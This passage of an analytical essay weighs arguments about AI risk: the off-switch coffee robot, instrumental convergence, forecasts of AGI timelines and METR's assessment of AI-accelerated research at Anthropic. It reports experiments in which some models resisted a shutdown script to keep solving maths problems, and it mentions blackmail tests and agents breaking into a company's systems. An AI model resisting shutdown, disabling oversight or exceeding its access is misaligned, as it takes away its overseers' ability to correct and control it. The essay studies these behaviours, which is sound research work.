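| Original example | 0.9 | 1.0 | Disable |
| Disabling carries a 20% risk of losing the coffee | 0.9 | 0.8 | Leave alone |
| The objective subtracts 0.5 for disabling the switch | 0.9 | 0.5 | Leave alone |
| The robot has already delivered the coffee | 0 still to gain | 0 still to gain | No difference |

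Zador's objection, in the second row, is that killing people is a dangerous way to get coffee, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun made two similar replies. He pointed out that even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, and he thought that a second machine designed only to neutralise the first would beat it. These threats would deter a weak robot, but they depend on people remaining able to carry them out. Zador added that an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

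LeCun also made the argument in the last row, which is that once the coffee arrives, the robot has no further reason to protect itself. That is true of coffee, but a task like "make as much money as possible on the stock market", which another participant suggested, is never finished.

LeCun emphasized the third row most. He wrote that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, or to leave themselves no way of adding new ones. He compared this to building cars without brakes. In the arithmetic, a penalty works perfectly if it covers what the robot does. If the penalty applies only to disabling the switch, and the robot can lock the kitchen door instead, the expected value goes back to 1.

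Russell replied that designers set wrong objectives all the time. He gave the example of LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which had built a system to maximise clicks and later dropped that objective because it was the wrong one. LeCun thought the example supported him, since Facebook had noticed and corrected the problem. By the end, he accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed objective and that people must therefore be able to update it. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a machine both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. Yoshua Bengio, who had tried to summarise the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem and Russell might not.

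Pinker considers an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam, and argues that such scenarios are "self-refuting". He says they assume that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume that the AI can rewire brains but cannot understand what its makers meant. In his view, weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence, so an engineer could not forget to include them. His response to the prospect of a malevolent, tamperproof computer is that people should not build one.

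He is partly right about interpretation. Language models usually understand what a vague request means, so the literal-minded genie is a poor picture of them. But by his own distinction between intelligence and motivation, an AI could understand that the townspeople do not want to drown and still have no goal that makes their wishes matter. His point about testing is harder to dismiss. He notes that industrial, domestic and transport deaths have fallen by more than 95 percent from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. That method works well when each accident is small enough to learn from.

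### A robot that is unsure what people want

Russell thought a machine could be built that would not resist being switched off, and he and his colleagues had described one three years before the debate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the robot a different objective. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is not sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

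Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent chance to the coffee being good for the person (worth 1) and a 40 percent chance to it being bad for them (worth −1), perhaps because of a heart condition. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person always decides correctly whether to switch it off, it delivers the coffee only when the coffee is good, so waiting is worth 0.6. Disabling the switch would throw away useful information, because this robot treats shutdown as evidence of a mistake, not as an accident as the first robot did.

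The result changes if the person is fallible. When the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 − *e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40 percent. If the robot is 95 percent sure that the coffee is good, acting at once is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth 0.95 − *e*, so the robot should act without permission if the error rate is above 5 percent. In this simple version, the robot defers only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

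A robot therefore needs the right amount of uncertainty about its goal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot too certain of the goal has less reason to accept correction from an irrational person, while one that is too uncertain will wait so often that it is of little use. The model also assumes that developers can give a machine the goal of serving people's real interests. They then have less need to specify those interests exactly, but a robot that is uncertain about the wrong objective may have no reason to defer.

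### How common the incentive is

Alexander Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of power-seeking at the time, later criticised both sides of the Facebook debate. In *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he wrote that they should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that a machine learns to seek it. Russell's example shows that the incentive can exist, but not how many goals produce it.

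One way to make the question exact is to choose the goals at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls something a convergent instrumental goal if a rational agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to pursue it. Turner and his colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2021. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains, they defined the power of a state as its average value across many possible reward functions, then showed that in a wide class of environments, the best strategies for random rewards tend to lead to states with more power.

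Suppose a machine can reach three different outcomes if it stays on but only one if someone switches it off, and that its goal is a random ranking of the four. The best outcome is one of the three with probability 3/4, so for most goals the machine does best by staying on. But this counts "off" as a single outcome. The world goes on after the machine is switched off, so if its goal is about the world, there may be just as many outcomes to rank with the machine off as with it on. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with random desires and found a bias towards keeping options open and preserving one's desires, but gave no better than even odds that such an agent would promote its own survival.

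Developers do not choose goals at random, either. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. In a companion paper, he explains that it is not enough to show that survival helps with one goal, because a machine may have other goals, such as respect for human preferences, that count against resisting. A catastrophe that destroyed people and institutions would also badly set back the many goals that depend on them. Turner himself has since warned against treating reward as a goal. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour, and the trained system need not be trying to get more reward.

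These objections don't refute Russell's logic, but they make it much less certain how far it applies. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems behave like the coffee robot.

### Tests of resistance to shutdown

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines the most comprehensive test so far of whether AI models resist being shut down, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Schlatter's team gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the researchers told each model that using the command again would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

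Samuel could have explained this result. The researchers had told the models to finish a task, and avoiding interruption is a subsidiary intention that follows from that instruction. The models did not need a will to survive to act this way, and the test gives no evidence that they had one.

When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time, which is harder to explain. Telling it to accept shutdown even if this interrupted its work lowered the rate only to 67 percent. The rate fell to 2 percent when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. A machine that did only what it was told would have stopped the first time, although Grok 4 had two conflicting instructions and the early wording may not have made clear which took priority.

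Three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when a team at Google DeepMind told them how to shut themselves down, by continuing to request the next problem. They also stopped resisting when the team told them why they had to shut down, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace them. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more when given that reason. The finding supports LeCun's view that simple safeguards can work, provided that somebody realises they are needed.

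Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers act to prevent it. He denies that these results show much about catastrophes. The models were solving mathematics problems and could not do significant harm, the study covered a single task, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that continued after a clear request to allow shutdown. His caution seems justified. A model that skips a shutdown script to finish mathematics problems may behave quite differently when resisting would kill people, and nobody can test this directly.

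The blackmail tests of 2025 had higher stakes, but only within an invented story, which Claude may have treated as fiction. They are therefore weak evidence about what it would do in an ordinary office. But harmful subsidiary goals have also appeared outside invented settings. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the real systems of the company Hugging Face.

Thorstad is right that a high rate of resistance in a harmless task does not predict resistance in a catastrophe. For the same reason, a machine that never resists in testing after a carefully worded instruction may still disobey in a situation that the instruction's author never imagined.

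## The claim that the danger is too distant

In an interview published in February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He explained this most fully in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. In hundreds of years, he said, people might have colonised Mars and pollution might be killing them there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". An evil AI might likewise appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work productively on something so far away.

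Ng used the comparison again at a conference in San Francisco in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he admitted that robots might one day be intelligent enough for people to worry about them killing anyone. He did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes a version in which Ng distinguished intelligence from sentience. That distinction does not address Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent for coffee and disables its off switch to finish the errand, because the robot needs neither sentience nor malice to do so.

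### What the Mars comparison assumes

Overpopulation on Mars is centuries away and would build up slowly, and nobody can do anything useful about it today. The comparison works only if AI risk shares all three features, and a danger can have some without the others. For example, an asteroid due to strike in two hundred years is distant, but its impact would be sudden.

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is reassuring largely because overpopulation builds up slowly. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes him as saying that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". Martian colonists would have that time because a settlement fills up over generations, so they could see it happening and build more housing. People would not have that chance with an AI system that concealed its aims until it was too capable to stop.

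Distance doesn't make early work useless either. Engineers design nuclear waste storage sites that should not leak for thousands of years. They can do this because they know what the waste is and how it decays. Ng could fairly reply that nobody in 2015 knew what a dangerous AI would look like, but that objection is about ignorance rather than distance, and it would apply equally to a machine due next year.

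Ng was also describing how he spent his own time. A researcher can reasonably leave a problem to others, but that doesn't mean nobody should work on it.

Russell raised another problem with the comparison in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, but the world was already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there.

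Russell's version also assumes something, that somebody is building a rocket that can make the trip. DeepMind had pursued general AI since 2010, and OpenAI began with the same aim in December 2015, but whether their methods could succeed was an open question. Ng could also have answered that the passengers would notice the missing air before boarding. Still, Russell is right about the planning, because people can recognise the problem of breathing on Mars, and begin to study it, long before they know the launch date.

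### What the official reports concluded

Ng had already served on a panel on the long-term future of AI when he said he did not want to sit on a committee. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened the panel in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later ran the Allen Institute for AI.

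Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But it also saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems.

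Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, later recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the participants thought developments in the field required careful study but no urgent action. The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel found them too alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly, according to Selman, because machine perception had finally started to work. That was a sensible reason to reconsider, but it also suggests that the earlier comfort depended on how badly the systems of 2009 worked, not on an estimate of how long the remaining problems would take.

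Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. The study panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Etzioni was also a member of this panel, and its chair, Peter Stone, had served on the AAAI panel, so the two reports are not fully independent. The AI100 report looked only about fourteen years ahead, so its conclusion does not rule out a threat that arrives later but within its readers' lifetimes.

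In one passage the report went further and said that a race of superhuman robots was probably not even possible. Russell objected in IEEE Spectrum that it gave no arguments or evidence for this. He suspected tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what looked like an attack, and found it odd to defend AI by saying that it would never reach its goals. He was guessing about motives, but he was right that a claim of impossibility needs an argument.

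In October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

It supported this with a better argument than distance. It held that the government's near-term policies should be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and fund research on the longer-term ones. This is a claim about *r*, the share of the risk that people remove by starting now on the long-term problem. If work on today's problems prepares people for tomorrow's, separate preparation adds little. The argument is convincing for problems like computer security, which matter in either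 case, but weaker for problems that today's systems don't yet have, such as how to test a machine that can deceive its testers better than they can detect deception.

### Etzioni's survey, and the reply

Etzioni wanted better evidence about what researchers believed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had relied on surveys he conducted with the philosopher Vincent Müller, and Etzioni had some reason to distrust the results. One group surveyed was attendees of a conference on AGI, who were likely to be enthusiasts. About 64 percent of them replied, compared with 31 percent of everyone invited, and they tended to give earlier dates.

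According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent an anonymous survey on Etzioni's behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions to the field. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when the Fellows thought it would be achieved. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41 percent.

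| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that definition 92.5 percent of the respondents agreed with him. The headline said that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

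Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had asked about a date rather than a threat, and that a person can think a machine is thirty years away and still worry about it. Russell was an example, because he was one of the Fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom was another, since he had written that the dates in his own surveys were probably too early and that his argument did not depend on an approaching breakthrough. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's reasoning would also justify ignoring the catastrophic risks of climate change.

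The same survey could have been reported very differently, they noted, because 75 percent of the Fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The answer "more than 25 years" also included both Fellows who expected it in 2042 and Fellows who expected it in 3000, though only the second group would agree with Ng.

Dafoe and Russell cited a different survey, in which Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level machine intelligence. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 had replied, and people who worry about a subject may be more willing to answer questions about it. Neither survey reliably shows what the whole field feared in 2016, though Etzioni's is better evidence on timing.

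Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by his data and wrote that "time will tell", and he later listed signs that would show when it was time to worry. No Fellow had chosen the first answer in the table, which was that a machine would meet Bostrom's definition within ten years. They were right, because no machine had done so by March 2026, when the ten years ended. The 25-year boundary is in 2041.

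### How well people have predicted AI

Sceptics have good historical reasons to discount predictions that AI is near. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Two predictions from the 1960s were also badly wrong. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

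Simon and Minsky knew the technology better than almost anyone, and they had seen programs prove theorems and play passable checkers. They wrongly assumed that the remaining abilities would be about as hard to achieve. Seeing an object and walking across a room turned out to be much harder for a machine than proving a theorem. Someone who now takes a machine's high scores in mathematics and programming as proof that general intelligence is close may be making the same mistake.

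Experts have also underestimated how soon a technology would arrive. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The first reactor ran in December 1942, and the first atomic bombs exploded in 1945.

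Rutherford's opinion was reasonable given the methods he knew, since bombarding atoms with particles took far more energy than it released. His error was to treat a limit on known methods as a limit on all methods. Physicists did not see how to build a chain reaction until they discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, so his opinion would still have looked reasonable for the first five of the twelve years, and most of the visible progress came in the last seven.

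A single failed prediction, whether Rutherford's or Simon's, cannot show whether AI is near or far. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong so quickly, and nobody collects the cases in which an eminent scientist dismissed an idea and was right. But experts have erred in both directions, so their dates for a new technology deserve wide margins. This helps the sceptic less than it may seem to, because a wide margin around a date forty years away includes dates that are quite close.

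A more systematic test comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on risks to humanity. The participants included AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores.

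An event with a probability of 2.3 percent should happen about once in 43 times, so a single miss does not discredit the people who made the forecast. The result counts somewhat in favour of the specialists, who thought it nearly four times as likely, although they did not expect it either. The miss also concerns one contest with clear rules and checkable answers, the kind of task on which AI has improved fastest. But it is a reason to be wary of relying on general forecasting skill, because superforecasters do well partly by assuming that the near future will resemble the recent past, and this assumption fails when the pace of progress changes.

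In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shortened their estimates of how soon AI could become smarter than people. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Hinton had thought such AI was 30 to 50 years away or more, and Bengio had thought it was decades or centuries away. After seeing what the new language models could do, both changed their estimates to about 5 to 20 years, though Hinton said he had little confidence in his. He left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the danger.

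Their reversals deserve some weight, because neither man had an obvious reason to want a conclusion that made much of his life's work look dangerous. But the two reversals aren't independent, since both men were reacting to the same few systems, and LeCun, who also saw those systems, did not change his mind. The reversals are better evidence that the old estimates were unreliable than that the new ones are right. If the people who knew neural networks best could move their dates by decades within a few months, they had little basis for their earlier confidence that there was plenty of time.

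### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The largest published survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without serious disruption. In the previous survey, only a year earlier, the date had been 2060.

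The same survey also shows how unreliable such dates are. The combined forecast for when every *occupation* would become fully automatable was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Many respondents evidently had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording of the question.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026 with a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system must do better than nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster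 in 2047.

Because of the "if," the experts' answers amount to roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80 percent), and the chance would reach 50 percent somewhat later. The dates are much earlier on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
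| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI, which must also pass a test of robotics | October 2032 |

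The forecasts differ partly because they define general AI differently, and a system could pass a list of tests long before it could replace nearly every professional. Who answers also matters, since people who choose to forecast AI on a website may expect more from it than others do. None of the groups puts general AI hundreds or thousands of years away, as Ng did in 2015. A sceptic in 2026 can still cite a panel of experts that expects AGI to be decades off and gives a 20 percent chance that it won't arrive this century.

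### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these forecasts predate the most detailed evidence so far on how fast AI is advancing inside a leading company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In findings published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

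Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier estimate, which Anthropic published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

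METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that the number was very uncertain. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the company would have reached about 1.2 without it.

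This is a partial form of recursive self-improvement, with people still in charge. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, not by doing whole projects alone, though METR saw signs that independent work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the company. A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

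METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. But METR found no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it was not confident because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

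Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR complained that the public must rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

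His second reason is serious, since publishing the method might worsen the danger that METR was measuring. But a company was still deciding which evidence about its own speed the public could see, in the same month that it planned to sell shares. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. It also reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

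The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or an obstacle could appear. He also noted that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it harder to accuse them of confirmation bias.

METR measured the pace of progress, but the argument that the danger is distant also depends on how much progress is still needed. Suppose AGI needed another 24 years of progress at the old pace. It would take about 18 years at 1.3 times that pace, 12 at twice the pace, and 8 at three times. If it needed 200 years of progress, doubling the pace would still leave a century. And a company can get faster at well-specified tasks without getting closer to an ability that those tasks don't test, as Simon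 and Minsky discovered. The assessment should shorten most people's forecasts somewhat, but it can't supply a date by itself.

### Distance and the time needed to prepare

In Russell's later version of the alien comparison, as TIME retells it, the aliens email to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an out-of-office reply. The reply is absurd because preparing for their arrival might take longer than that. If preparing took little time, the reply would be reasonable.

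The urgency of a danger depends on both how far away it is and how long preparation takes. The latest safe date to start preparing is the date the danger arrives minus the time needed to prepare. If the danger is hundreds of years away, as Ng originally estimated, this calculation supports waiting.

If the arrival is nearer and less certain, when to start preparing depends on which arrival date is used. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of machines that could do every task by 2047, and a 10 percent chance by 2027. If preparation takes 15 years, a figure chosen only for illustration, people can start in 2032 to be ready by 2047, but they should have started in 2012 to be ready by 2027.

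Both dates come from the same forecast, so a person who accepts it cannot dismiss the earlier one as alarmism. Planning around 2047 means accepting an even chance of being late. That is tolerable when being late would do little harm, but people don't buy fire insurance based on the year their house is most likely to burn down. When the possible loss is very large, the early date should count for more, even if it will probably turn out to be wrong.

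A sceptic can accept this arithmetic and still object to the figure of 15 years. Nobody has measured how long it takes to make a superintelligent machine safe, and the subtraction works only if early work counts towards the total. The language models that now worry people did not exist in 2012, so the sceptic may reasonably ask what work anyone could have started then.

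## The claim that nothing useful can be done yet

In May 2024 a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. Yann LeCun replied on X that engineers should first have at least "a hint of a design" for a machine smarter than a house cat, according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In a passage that Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* reproduces, he imagined someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that such aircraft would have been difficult to make safe before the turbojet was invented, and that decades of careful engineering later made them safe without any magic recipe.

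LeCun had already applied the comparison to regulation in a Financial Times interview, which Today in the Markets reposted. He said that regulating leading AI models at that point would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, and he called the debate on existential risk "very premature".

The comparison is a serious argument because safety depends on the details of a design. An engineer makes a jet engine safe by learning how hot its blades can get, how they crack, and whether the casing will hold a blade that breaks off. Nobody can study those things without an engine. A committee on the future of ocean travel in 1925 might well have worried about airships and spent its money on the wrong machine. If the same is true of AI, early safety work is wasted even if the machine arrives soon.

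The history of flying supports only part of this. Nobody in 1925 could have written sensible rules for jet airliners, but British investigators were already studying air crashes, and governments had begun to certify aircraft and pilots. Alan Griffith, at the British government's aircraft laboratory in Farnborough, had worked out why small cracks make a material break. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air after repeated pressurisation had weakened their cabins. Engineers later built on Griffith's theory to decide how often to inspect airliners for cracks.

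LeCun could reply that Griffith was studying the strength of materials engineers already used, not preparing for jet travel. That is much like the White House's 2016 advice to work mainly on the problems AI already had.

The claim that the design is unknown was also truer in 2015 than it is now. In June 2023 LeCun agreed that language models were unsafe but said they were not the future of AI. *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'* (Kahn, 2023) reports his prediction that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. Three years later the leading companies still build on them. LeCun may yet be right that human-level AI needs a different design, but if a successor of today's models could become dangerous, engineers already have similar systems to study.

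### When each kind of work is worth most

Even if early technical research is mostly wasted, other early work may not be. In July 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work on such risks does the most good. He began with a point in LeCun's favour, that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to foresee what form it will take. A researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may later find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

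Other work loses value if people put it off. Ord's first example is "course setting", or changing direction, which does more good the earlier it happens. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, began in 2000 as an attempt to speed up the development of AI. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to fear the technology, and by 2005 the institute was working on the risks. If he had changed his mind only in 2020, the institute would have spent twenty years working against its later purpose.

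The same logic applies to what Ord calls self-improvement, because a degree, political influence or a better-run organisation is worth more to people who have thirty years left to use it.

The growth of resources can matter even more. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting people early could well produce a hundred hours of work. Recruitment levels off once the people easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

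Ord's remaining reason for starting early is "serial depth", meaning that some steps can't begin until earlier ones are finished, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If a research problem needs eight such steps of two years each, it takes sixteen years, however many people join in at the end. Ord was least certain of this factor, because examples from business suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

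He therefore agreed with LeCun about much of the technical research but disagreed about waiting. The survey he used put human-level AI roughly 25 to 35 years away, and he recommended focusing over the next decade more on people, resources and direction than on technical research. He made an exception for research that would show whether the risk was credible or would earn the subject academic respect.

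A sceptic can object that recruits are useful only if they eventually have something to do. People who have organised for twenty years around a danger nobody understands may also find it hard to admit they were wrong about it. And Ord offered his figures of a tenth and a hundred as plausible guesses, not measurements.

### Planning without a date

Ord's advice in 2014 assumed that people probably had decades. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), he considered how to plan when nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. His median estimate for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals is 2038, close to the date in the survey he used in 2014. But his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years, and he sees about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within five years.

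Ord compares officials who plan around whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year. He also doesn't think governments can wait for the date to become clear, because it will probably stay unclear until the machines have almost arrived, and by then only crude responses will be possible.

The same uncertainty is a reason not to give up on slow projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write and have an effect, so on Ord's forecast it has a one in five chance of coming too late and keeps 80 percent of its expected value. Ord also recalls that about ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who answered Etzioni's survey. Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their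 help. This shows that an early start can produce experts by the time governments ask for them, although Ord chose a successful example, and the number of practitioners doesn't show that they have made AI safer.

An uncertain date also changes which work deserves priority. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) presents a model that includes the point that many people will get the chance to prepare for a machine that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can prepare for one that arrives in ten.

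The model is for problems so poorly understood that their difficulty could vary by a factor of a hundred or more. Cotton-Barratt assumes that each doubling of the total work on such a problem adds about the same chance of solving it. One extra year of work then matters less the more work other people will do. Added to a total of 100 years, it is worth ten times as much as it is when added to 1,000. This gives a formula for comparing work aimed at an early arrival with work aimed at a late one:

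value of early-aimed work ÷ value of late-aimed work = (chance of early arrival ÷ chance of late arrival) × (usefulness of present work if early ÷ usefulness if late) × (total work by the late date ÷ total work by the early date)

Usefulness here means how much a year of work now is worth compared with a year of work just before the machine arrives. It is lower if the machine arrives later, because it is harder to foresee what work will be needed.

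| | AI arrives in 2036 | AI arrives in 2066 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 50% |
| Usefulness of a year's work now | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total work by then | 5,000 researcher-years | 50,000 researcher-years |

The three ratios are 0.2, 2 and 10, which multiply to 4, so a year of work aimed at 2036 is worth four times as much as a year aimed at 2066, even though the later date is five times as likely. If people did only 10,000 researcher-years of work by 2066, the product would be 0.8, and a year aimed at 2066 would be worth slightly more.

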